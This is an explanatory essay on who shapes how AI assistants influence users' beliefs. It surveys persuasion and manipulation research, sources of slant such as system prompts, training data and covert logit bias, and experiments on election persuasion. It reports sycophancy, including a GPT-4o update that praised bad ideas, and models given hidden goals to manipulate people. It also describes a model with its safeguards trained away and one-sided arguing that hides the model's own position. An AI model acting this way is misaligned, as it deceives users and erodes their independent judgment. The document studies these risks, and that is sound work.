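# Who decides what an AI tells its users is true, and whether that decision can be made visible

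## How an AI's answers shape belief, and where the choices are made

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word, which lets it write whole replies. People ask assistants for facts, but they also ask what to think about a law, a medical treatment or a quarrel at work. A search engine returns a list of pages for the reader to compare, whereas an assistant usually writes a single reply, so most of the selecting and weighing is done before the reader sees it.

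People and companies decide how an AI selects and weighs the information in its answers. A developer may train its assistant to give verdicts or to avoid them, and a shop that rents the assistant may instruct it to favour the shop's own goods. Both are examples of an influence choice, which is a decision by whoever builds, runs or pays for an AI system about how its answers should affect what users believe or do. Who should make influence choices, and whether outsiders can see them, are now practical questions in law and product design.

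### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is the broadest term, covering anything that changes what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion uses threats, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion is communication that changes a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist.

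Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation works by deceiving them, hiding its purpose or bypassing their judgment. El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI's output manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to make their decisions worse. They admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

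In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as any process in which an AI system changes what its users believe, without requiring the intent that the word "persuasion" normally implies. Their best example is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check its conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient and said so publicly, though Google had no wish to convince him of that. If persuasion required intent, we would have to say either that LaMDA's replies did not persuade him or that LaMDA had a motive.

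A less dramatic and probably more typical case comes from an experiment by Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and a 1968 student protest. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to write as a historian and teacher. The AI summaries were factually accurate, but their readers gave slightly more liberal opinions on related issues than Wikipedia's readers did, averaging 3.57 rather than 3.47 on a five-point scale.

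The effect is small, at a tenth of a point, and the evidence covers only two events. Many studies would miss such an effect because they record only whether people change sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) separates a "belief switch", where someone reverses their position, from a "belief shift", where they only move along the scale. Accurate text can cause a shift through emphasis alone, even if nobody planned it. Planning matters for blame, but a company that learns of such a slant and leaves it in place has made a choice about how it influences users.

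### Six true answers to one question

Rent control, a legal limit on rents or on how fast they may rise, is a good test case because it is politically contested and researchers have studied it for decades. Zohran Mamdani won New York's mayoral election on a promise to freeze rents in nearly two million homes (Fortune, 2025). In Massachusetts, the state's highest court removed a rent-control question from the November 2026 ballot because of its wording (Axios, *Massachusetts high court rejects rent control ballot question*, 2026).

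The evidence on the effects of rent control is fairly consistent, but it doesn't establish whether the policy is worthwhile. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, a paper for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, sorted studies by result. Controlled rents fell in 56 of 65 studies, the supply of housing shrank in 12 of 16, and rents in uncontrolled homes rose in 14 of 17. This count weights weak and strong studies equally, so it is useful to read it alongside a single careful study. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, followed San Francisco residents after the city extended rent control. Tenants who gained protection became nearly 20% more likely to stay at their address. Their landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15%, which raised rents across the city by 5.1%.

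Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether her city should adopt rent control. The assistant could give her any of six replies without making a false statement of fact.

The AI could give a verdict and state its uncertainty: "Probably not, if the goal is cheaper housing across the city. Most studies link rent control to lower rents in the homes it covers and a smaller supply overall. The direction of those effects is fairly clear, but their size in your city is uncertain." This verdict depends mostly on the goal. Somebody prioritized city-wide affordability over security for current tenants, and the answer doesn't tell the user that choosing the other goal might reverse the verdict.

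Or it could report expert consensus: "In a 2024 poll of US economists, 74% disagreed that a 5% cap on annual rent rises would make middle-income Americans substantially better off. Only 2% agreed." The figures come from the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* and are weighted by each economist's confidence. But the poll concerned a federal proposal for landlords with more than 50 units, so it is a poor match for a city ordinance. And economists have no special authority on what a city owes the people who already live there.

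A balanced survey of the debate might read: "Supporters argue that rent control steadies housing costs and lets tenants stay in their communities. Critics argue that it discourages building and raises rents elsewhere." The first sentence fairly summarizes *National Rent Control* (2026), the Climate and Community Institute's proposal for a nationwide policy. But a user who read this survey would not learn how well the evidence supports each side. By Kholodilin's count, both sides are mostly right, and knowing that would help her more than knowing that they disagree.

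Perhaps she has said she cares most about current residents keeping their homes. An answer based on her values could then be: "San Francisco's experience supports rent control by that measure. Protected tenants were more likely to stay, and existing residents seem to have benefited overall." Diamond, McQuade and Qian draw that conclusion in a research brief for the Cato Institute, and add that future residents bore 42% of the losses from higher rents. Her stated values don't include future residents, and the answer gives her no reason to consider whether they should.

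If she sounds worried, the assistant might reassure her: "It makes sense to feel anxious about your rent. Tenants in controlled homes usually pay less, and they tend to stay longer." This reply leaves out the drawbacks of rent control, which may be the omission that harms her most. Costs usually go up for renters in buildings the law exempts. Even if the law covers her building, she may face worse upkeep, since housing quality fell in 15 of the 20 studies that looked at it.

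Last, a landlords' association might pay for an answer written to persuade: "After San Francisco extended rent control, landlords cut rental supply by 15% and rents across the city rose. Ask your councillor to vote no." This answer omits the benefit to protected tenants. In their slides, *Rent Control Effects* (2020), Diamond, McQuade and Qian estimate that benefit at $2.9 billion, the same as their estimate of what higher rents cost renters as a whole. The answer also doesn't disclose that someone chose the conclusion before the assistant picked the evidence. If the association's role stays hidden, the answer counts as manipulation because it hides its purpose, even though its factual claims are true. A tenants' union could also pay for an answer that uses the same study to argue the opposite.

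### When the facts are settled

Now suppose she asks whether human activity is warming the climate. It is, and that changes which of the six replies an honest company could defend.

The verdict still works, provided it expresses uncertainty only about things that are uncertain, such as the pace of warming in her region. A "probably" in front of the main claim would mislead her. The report of expert consensus becomes a stronger answer, because climate scientists do have special authority on this question. The balanced survey no longer works, for a reason that Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) call "both-sidesism" in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that treating unequal views equally misleads people about how credible each one is.

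A user's values are relevant to what should be done about global warming but not to whether it is happening, so an answer that distorts the facts to suit those values fails. El-Sayed and colleagues describe how this could happen. An assistant learns that a user does not believe people are changing the climate, then shows that user less material that contradicts this belief. Every sentence left in the answer could still be true. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Reassuring the user instead of answering also fails, although a kind tone does no harm.

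Persuasion is hard to judge because both the method and the truth of the conclusion matter. Scientists and teachers routinely argue for true conclusions openly and from evidence. Someone arguing for a false conclusion can avoid false statements only by leaving out most of what we know, and frightening people into a belief is manipulation even if the belief is true.

An assistant's answer depends heavily on whether it treats a question as one of fact or of value, and many questions involve both. It is close to settled whether rents fall in controlled homes, but not whether a city should accept the side effects. Kholodilin reports many adverse effects, but says that whether to welcome some effects, including higher home ownership, is "a matter of political value judgements rather than economics". Deciding where a reply draws the line between fact and value also influences what users believe,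 and may be the least visible of the choices that do.

### Where the choice enters

An influence choice can enter an assistant's answers at eight points, from the text the model learns from to the money behind a recommendation.

| Point of entry | Who controls it | What the user can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The developer selects it; publishers and governments shape what there is to select | Almost nothing, unless the developer documents its sources |
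| Post-training | The developer | Only the behaviour that results |
| Behaviour specification | The developer | The text, if the developer publishes it |
| System prompt | The company running the assistant, often a customer of the developer | Usually nothing, though prompts sometimes leak |
| Retrieved sources | The company running the search, and whoever wrote the pages | The sources the reply cites, but not the ones it passed over |
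| Memory of the user | The company running the assistant, and the user where settings allow | Some of the stored facts, rarely their effect on a reply |
| Word probabilities | Whoever operates the model | Nothing |
| Paid placement | The company running the assistant, and the advertiser | A label, if the company adds one |

Outsiders can influence an AI's answers most through its training data. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for passages matching news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million such documents, which made up 1.64% of the Chinese portion and were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then trained Llama 2, an open model, further on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its replies in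 Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

Nobody outside the companies can run that test on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues compared replies to prompts in different languages. Nine annotators judged replies about China's leaders and institutions without knowing the language of the prompt. They rated the reply to the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons, according to the researchers' project page. Chinese-language text might be more favourable for other reasons, and the researchers concede that none of their six studies is decisive on its own.

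Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media, which makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). This can happen without any AI company intending it, but a developer can also decide deliberately and openly what goes into the training data. The paper introducing the multilingual model *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that its developers filtered out Russian state propaganda, partly because Russian law suppresses the opposing view on some topics.

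After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to answer in preferred ways, a stage called post-training. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues put 220 contested questions to six models. They forced each model to pick a side, then in fresh conversations asked it to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way. All six could argue either side at nearly full strength, but they differed when the task was to help a user think. On public policy, three models mostly followed the user's lean, and Grok 4.6 moved towards its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies.

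Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training produces these differences, deliberately or not. The inference is strong for Muse Glimmer and Alibaba's Qwen, which behaved quite differently even though both ran on the researchers' own machines, where no company's hidden instructions could interfere. Of the replies that argued one-sidedly against the user's stated position, 85% never mentioned that the model had a position of its own. Other AI models scored the replies, and each kind of request used a single English template, so the exact percentages may not hold in other settings.

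Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, and some publish these specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A company that builds a product on the model then adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users usually can't see. A few words in the system prompt can greatly change the model's answers. Shu and colleagues recall that xAI's Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims.

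Many assistants also search the web before they reply, and the pages they retrieve can determine the answer. In September 2025, The Regulatory Review's *What to Do When the Rent is Too High?* reported that the economic feasibility of rent control "divides economists". Less than six weeks later, Fortune wrote that economists "universally" hate rent control. An assistant could cite either article faithfully, but a tenant who asked about rent control would get a different picture of expert opinion depending on which one it retrieved.

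Memory lets an AI system personalise its answers using information it has or infers about the user. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation by itself, and argue that it is sometimes a duty, as when someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to them. The same information also makes manipulation easier, for instance by showing which users are prone to anxiety and so easier to frighten.

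Adjusting word probabilities is the most technical of the eight points and the hardest to notice. At each step a model gives every candidate for the next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) a score. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. Software between the model and the user can add a bonus to some scores before the draw. In the notation of Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a word $w$ with original probability $P(w)$ gets the new probability

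$$P'(w) \propto P(w)\,e^{\lambda s(w)},$$

where $s(w)$ measures how well the word serves the operator's aim and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Say a sentence beginning "Rent control" is equally likely to continue with "protects" or "discourages". A bonus of 1.1 for "protects" triples its weight, and the odds go from even to three in four. Both words remain possible, and either can open a true sentence. Repeated over thousands of words, the push can decide whether readers mostly meet regulation as a safeguard or as a burden.

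The method works on real models. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a fixed set of such bonuses and penalties that promotes some words and suppresses others throughout a reply. Companies have also used related techniques harmlessly, to watermark AI text so that software can recognise it. Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider uses such techniques to slant political or commercial answers, but the paper proves that answers alone cannot reveal which layer produced a slant.

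Paid placement, unlike the other seven, is a motive, and it can act through several of them. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user who asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner and is given the name of a restaurant that pays for "airtime". The company could arrange this with a line in the system prompt, search results tilted in the restaurant's favor or a bonus on its name. Camargo adds subtler versions, such as pairing the sponsor with words like "reliable" or mentioning only its rivals' drawbacks. Because the recommendation is itself the advertisement, a regulator can't point to a separate box, as it could with an ordinary advertisement.

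### Declining to answer, and giving both sides

Fisher and colleagues argue that a company cannot avoid all this by having its assistant decline contested questions, because taking no position implicitly favours whichever side is already stronger. A refusal can also keep people from information they need, such as their rights. Answering a related question instead also introduces a slant. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of that share.

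Always giving both sides is little better, because someone has to decide how many sides there are and which are reasonable. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that he thought neutrality of effect was impossible for institutions that shape public opinion.

Declining to give a verdict may still intrude less than the alternatives. Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and a tenant who gets no verdict can look for one elsewhere. But somebody has to choose that policy, and users cannot tell what the model would say without it. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, the two models that withheld verdicts on public policy looked almost identical, but when forced to choose on the same questions, Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73% of them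 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 4%.

Every way of answering involves a choice about how to influence users, and that choice could fall to developers, users, governments or the public. Developers already control most of the eight points where these choices are made. Users control little beyond their memory settings and can switch to another assistant. Governments can write rules for assistants, and some already influence the training data through the press they control. The public could act through citizens' panels or independent bodies, but it controls none of the eight points by default.

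## How strongly AI conversations change opinions, and what personalisation adds

How much it matters who decides how an AI influences people depends partly on how much the AI can change their opinions. Researchers have measured this in experiments with more than 100,000 participants in total. In nearly all of these experiments, they instructed a model to argue for one side, so the results show how persuasive an AI can be when someone wants it to persuade. They are weaker evidence about assistants that nobody has told to persuade.

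### What makes a model persuasive

The largest set of experiments comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK, who rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models and then rated it again. The opinions covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group who had no persuasive conversation. (This is a belief shift, not the share of people who changed sides.)

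Larger models were modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though researchers believe the two are the same size. On the study's trend line, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add less than that.

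Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models themselves. They trained a "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the most promising one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating the older GPT-4o. Across the experiments, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Anyone can download a model of that size, so safeguards on the big commercial models would not stop a determined campaign from building its own persuasive model.

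Prompting had the next largest effect, with gains of up to 27%. The researchers tried eight instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. The most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

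The models that made the most claims also tended to make less accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and judged 81% accurate. They did most of the checking with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings they validated against those of professionals. When they told the March 2025 GPT-4o to argue from information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. When they combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

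The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people are persuaded. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. This is worrying because a company could train a model to persuade people, never ask it to lie, and still end up with a less truthful model.

### Does it help to know the user?

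Personal data made the AI only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using it: putting people's initial opinions and reasons into the prompt, training the model on conversations labelled with personal details, and training the reward model to choose replies that suited the individual. The average gain was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and the gain never exceeded one point.

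An experiment published a few months earlier had seemed to show something different. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold short timed debates against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents were told the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who did not have it. Equivalently, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive.

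That comparison changes two things at once, since the opponent is a machine and also has personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026 the researchers found a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) estimates that the personal facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Only 150 people faced each version of GPT-4, too few to determine whether personal data has no effect or more than doubles the odds.

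The format was also unusual. Participants argued for a side the researchers had assigned, and in every condition except personalised GPT-4 they tended to become more committed to it. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, so it couldn't present as many facts as the models in the larger study did. Personalisation may matter more when a persuader has little room for evidence, but nobody has shown this.

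Other results are mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT had fitted to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones, in studies with 1,788 participants in total. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The estimate by Hackenburg and colleagues deserves the most weight on political issues because it is by far the most precise.

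Personalisation may still be harmful. Even a model with no prior data about someone can read what they type and answer their objections, so these experiments measure only what extra data adds. Being able to respond may matter a good deal, since GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A handful of demographic facts is also a poor substitute for what an assistant remembers about someone who has confided in it for a year.

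### Elections

Opinions about a presidential candidate should be harder to change than opinions about a policy people have barely considered. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested opinions about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Before the 2024 US election, they assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Three rounds of messages increased support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that increase remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025).

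The effect varied with which candidate people already supported. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. People who already supported a model's candidate had less room to move on preference, but talking to it raised their stated likelihood of voting. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point. David Rand, who co-authored the study, told Scientific American that the US result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads.

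The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections. Canadians who talked to the model arguing for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the model arguing for his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Facts again accounted for much of the effect. The pro-Poilievre model increased intended votes for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, removing personalisation made no significant difference to vote choice, although it weakened the effect on turnout among supporters of one candidate.

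The largest shifts, which reached double digits, came from a smaller experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This fits the idea that AI persuades people most where their prior views are weakest. If so, AI can shift opinions more on local measures and obscure regulations than on presidential races, which makes the rent-control question from the previous section a more typical target.

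Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Someone who asks an assistant a neutral question has no such warning, so the experiments may understate how much AI changes opinions in ordinary use. They may also overstate it, because participants had agreed to sit through the conversation and most voters would not. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

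### Does the truth have an advantage?

Widespread persuasive AI might leave people better informed if true claims were much easier to argue for than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether true claims have this advantage in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a study of 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory.

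The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the conspiracy theory and raised it by 13.7 when it argued in favour, a gap that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference in the second experiment, where the standard model lowered belief by 12.9 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 11.9 when arguing for it. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it, and their trust in AI rose more.

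The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model remained about as good at rebutting conspiracy theories, lowering belief by 11.2 points, but became less effective at promoting them, raising belief by only 4.8 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made little attempt to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Those conversations reduced belief by 14.4 points.

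This seems to conflict with the finding that telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive. One explanation is that both sides of most policy debates have plenty of true things to say, so lies add little. Someone arguing that the moon landing was faked has far fewer, so a ban on falsehoods weakens their case more.

There was still a 4.8-point effect, and fact-checking the individual claims would not have caught the problem. In the third experiment, claims for conspiracy theories scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy and claims against them scored 91. The model misled people with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, as in the landlords' answer about rent control.

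Corrections worked well, at least in the short run. When a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, people in the first experiment ended up believing the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately, after a notice that the AI may have misled them, and few people misled by an assistant at home will get such a notice or an immediate correction.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

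Most experiments so far measure persuasion of any kind, whether fair or manipulative. A March 2026 Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tries to isolate manipulation by measuring how often a model attempted it and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using tasks about public policy, investments and health supplements. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group's model had the same kind of hidden goal, but the researchers told it not to deceive and gave it no instruction to manipulate. A third group read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers measured opinions and also actions, such as giving up part of a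 bonus payment for a cause.

An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal. A hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulation, but the 8.8% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use, where most assistants have no hidden goal.

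The model told to manipulate made more than three times as many manipulation attempts as the other model, but its effect on people did not rise in proportion. On public policy, both models changed more minds than the cards did and did not differ significantly from each other. In finance and health, the model told to manipulate did better on some measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and disparaging an out-group with more. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

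The AI's effect varied greatly by topic and country. It was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the model not instructed to manipulate strengthened people's existing beliefs less than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests its model on political questions in English-speaking countries therefore learns rather little about how it might influence investors in Mumbai.

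Akbulut and colleagues argue that attempts at manipulation are worth counting even when they fail, because they still disrespect a person's judgment. Counting attempts is also more practical, because a developer can do it before releasing a model, whereas measuring effects requires thousands of people. But this study suggests that the number of attempts is a poor substitute for measured effects.

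### Newer models, and what is left after ten months

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with the best human persuaders they could find. The persuaders included professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. There were cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had eight paid hours to research them.

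| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Lead of the AI, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. People were bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of these claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

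The AI also persuaded people to donate more real money. People who had talked to it gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The 2025 study had found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, so the decline probably continues well beyond that point. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a single 14-minute chat is still notable, but maintaining a larger shift in public opinion this way would require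 repeated conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters and other members of the public. The number of votes these conversations change is much less clear than their effects in the laboratory.

### From one conversation to a billion users

Most people who use AI never have a conversation like the ones in these experiments, so multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of users would overstate its reach. In the US experiment, the pro-Harris model increased intended votes for Harris by 2.1 percentage points. If one person in ten in an electorate of 100 million talked to a model arguing for the same candidate, an effect of that size would add about 210,000 votes, or 0.2% of the electorate. If the effect on vote intentions fades as the effect on candidate preferences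 did, about 70,000 of those votes would remain after a month. That could decide a very close election but would go unnoticed in most others.

Even one in ten may be too high, because a campaign's chatbot has to find voters and hold their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their conditions are hard to reproduce with people who aren't being paid, and that mass influence usually depends more on exposure than on persuasiveness.

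A general-purpose assistant doesn't have that problem, because its users come to it with their own questions, week after week. A slant in its answers could be far weaker than anything in these experiments and still reach many more people. The shift from the AI-written history summaries described earlier would be 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. We don't know whether small shifts like that add up over repeated conversations, level off, or fade between them, and this is probably the most important unknown here.

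The total also depends on whether different assistants lean the same way. If assistant $i$ has a share $s_i$ of users and moves their opinions by $e_i$ points on average, then average opinion moves by

$$\Delta = \sum_i s_i e_i.$$

If everyone uses a single assistant that shifts opinions by 2 points, the average moves by 2 points. With two equally popular assistants that shift opinions by 2 points in opposite directions, the average stays the same, but the two groups of users end up 4 points further apart. Competition between slanted assistants can therefore protect an election result while making the electorate more divided, and each user still gets a slanted answer.

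With many assistants, suppose that each one's lean is random, with a typical size of $\sigma$ and no preferred direction, and that any two leans have a correlation of $\rho$. The typical size of the overall shift is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

Ten equally popular assistants with unrelated leans would produce about 32% of the shift that a single assistant would. If one assistant has 60% of users and four others have 10% each, the figure is 63%. If the leans of the ten equal assistants have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 74%, and most of the benefit of having ten is lost. Some correlation is likely, because developers train on much of the same web text, including the state media that Waight, Yang and colleagues traced. The number of assistants on the market is therefore a poor measure of how well users are protected.

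Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides of a political contest have equal access to persuasive AI but rely on the same few models, the companies that supply those models could still tilt the result by deciding which positions they will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, and AI that argues from facts could leave people better informed than the political advertising it replaces. That depends on the AI's accuracy, which varied widely between models in the researchers' measurements.

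Users' one defence is to discount a source they think is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased. This should limit an openly partisan assistant's influence. But discounting doesn't protect users from a bias they haven't noticed, and it can also lead them to dismiss a correct answer.

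## When the developer decides and publishes its rules

If nobody intervenes, AI developers will keep making most of the choices about how AI influences users, because they control the training and write the rules that guide it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish those rules, and xAI, the company behind Grok, has published system prompts. One view is that developers should keep making these choices, provided everyone can read how they have made them.

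### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers can act faster than legislatures. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it praised plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

Developers also know things about their models that outsiders don't. Askell and Carlsmith give an example in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's behaviour specification. If a developer trains a model to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person, the model might learn the much broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding and cite no measurements for it. If it is right, a regulator could write a sensible-looking rule and get a worse assistant.

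A developer can also be held responsible when its assistant misleads people, and can lose customers and face lawsuits. This gives it a reason to be careful, but also a reason to avoid unpopular truths. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as one of its three goals.

Developers can also claim editorial rights. A newspaper chooses its own editorial position, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court reasoned in Moody v. NetChoice that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. Courts have not settled whether an AI's replies deserve the same protection. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to rule at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

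The last argument relies on competition. OpenAI gives companies that build on its models wide freedom, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market". But competition does little to cancel out slants that assistants share, as the arithmetic in the previous section showed, and customers can't reject an assistant for a slant they haven't noticed.

### Four rules compared

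OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024. The latest version, released on October 29, 2026 with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. Each rule has a rank, and nobody can override the highest-ranking rules, but users and business customers can override many of the others.

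Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment and less on rules. The comparison with xAI below uses the system prompts xAI published in 2025, which are much shorter and consist of working instructions.

**Contested political questions.** Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the assistant should give context on moral questions "without taking a stance", except on fundamental wrongs such as slavery and genocide. The 2026 version keeps objectivity as the default, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. Users and business customers may explicitly ask for a viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what the user prefers. An assistant that follows this rule won't argue for rent control merely because a tenant's old conversations sound left-wing.

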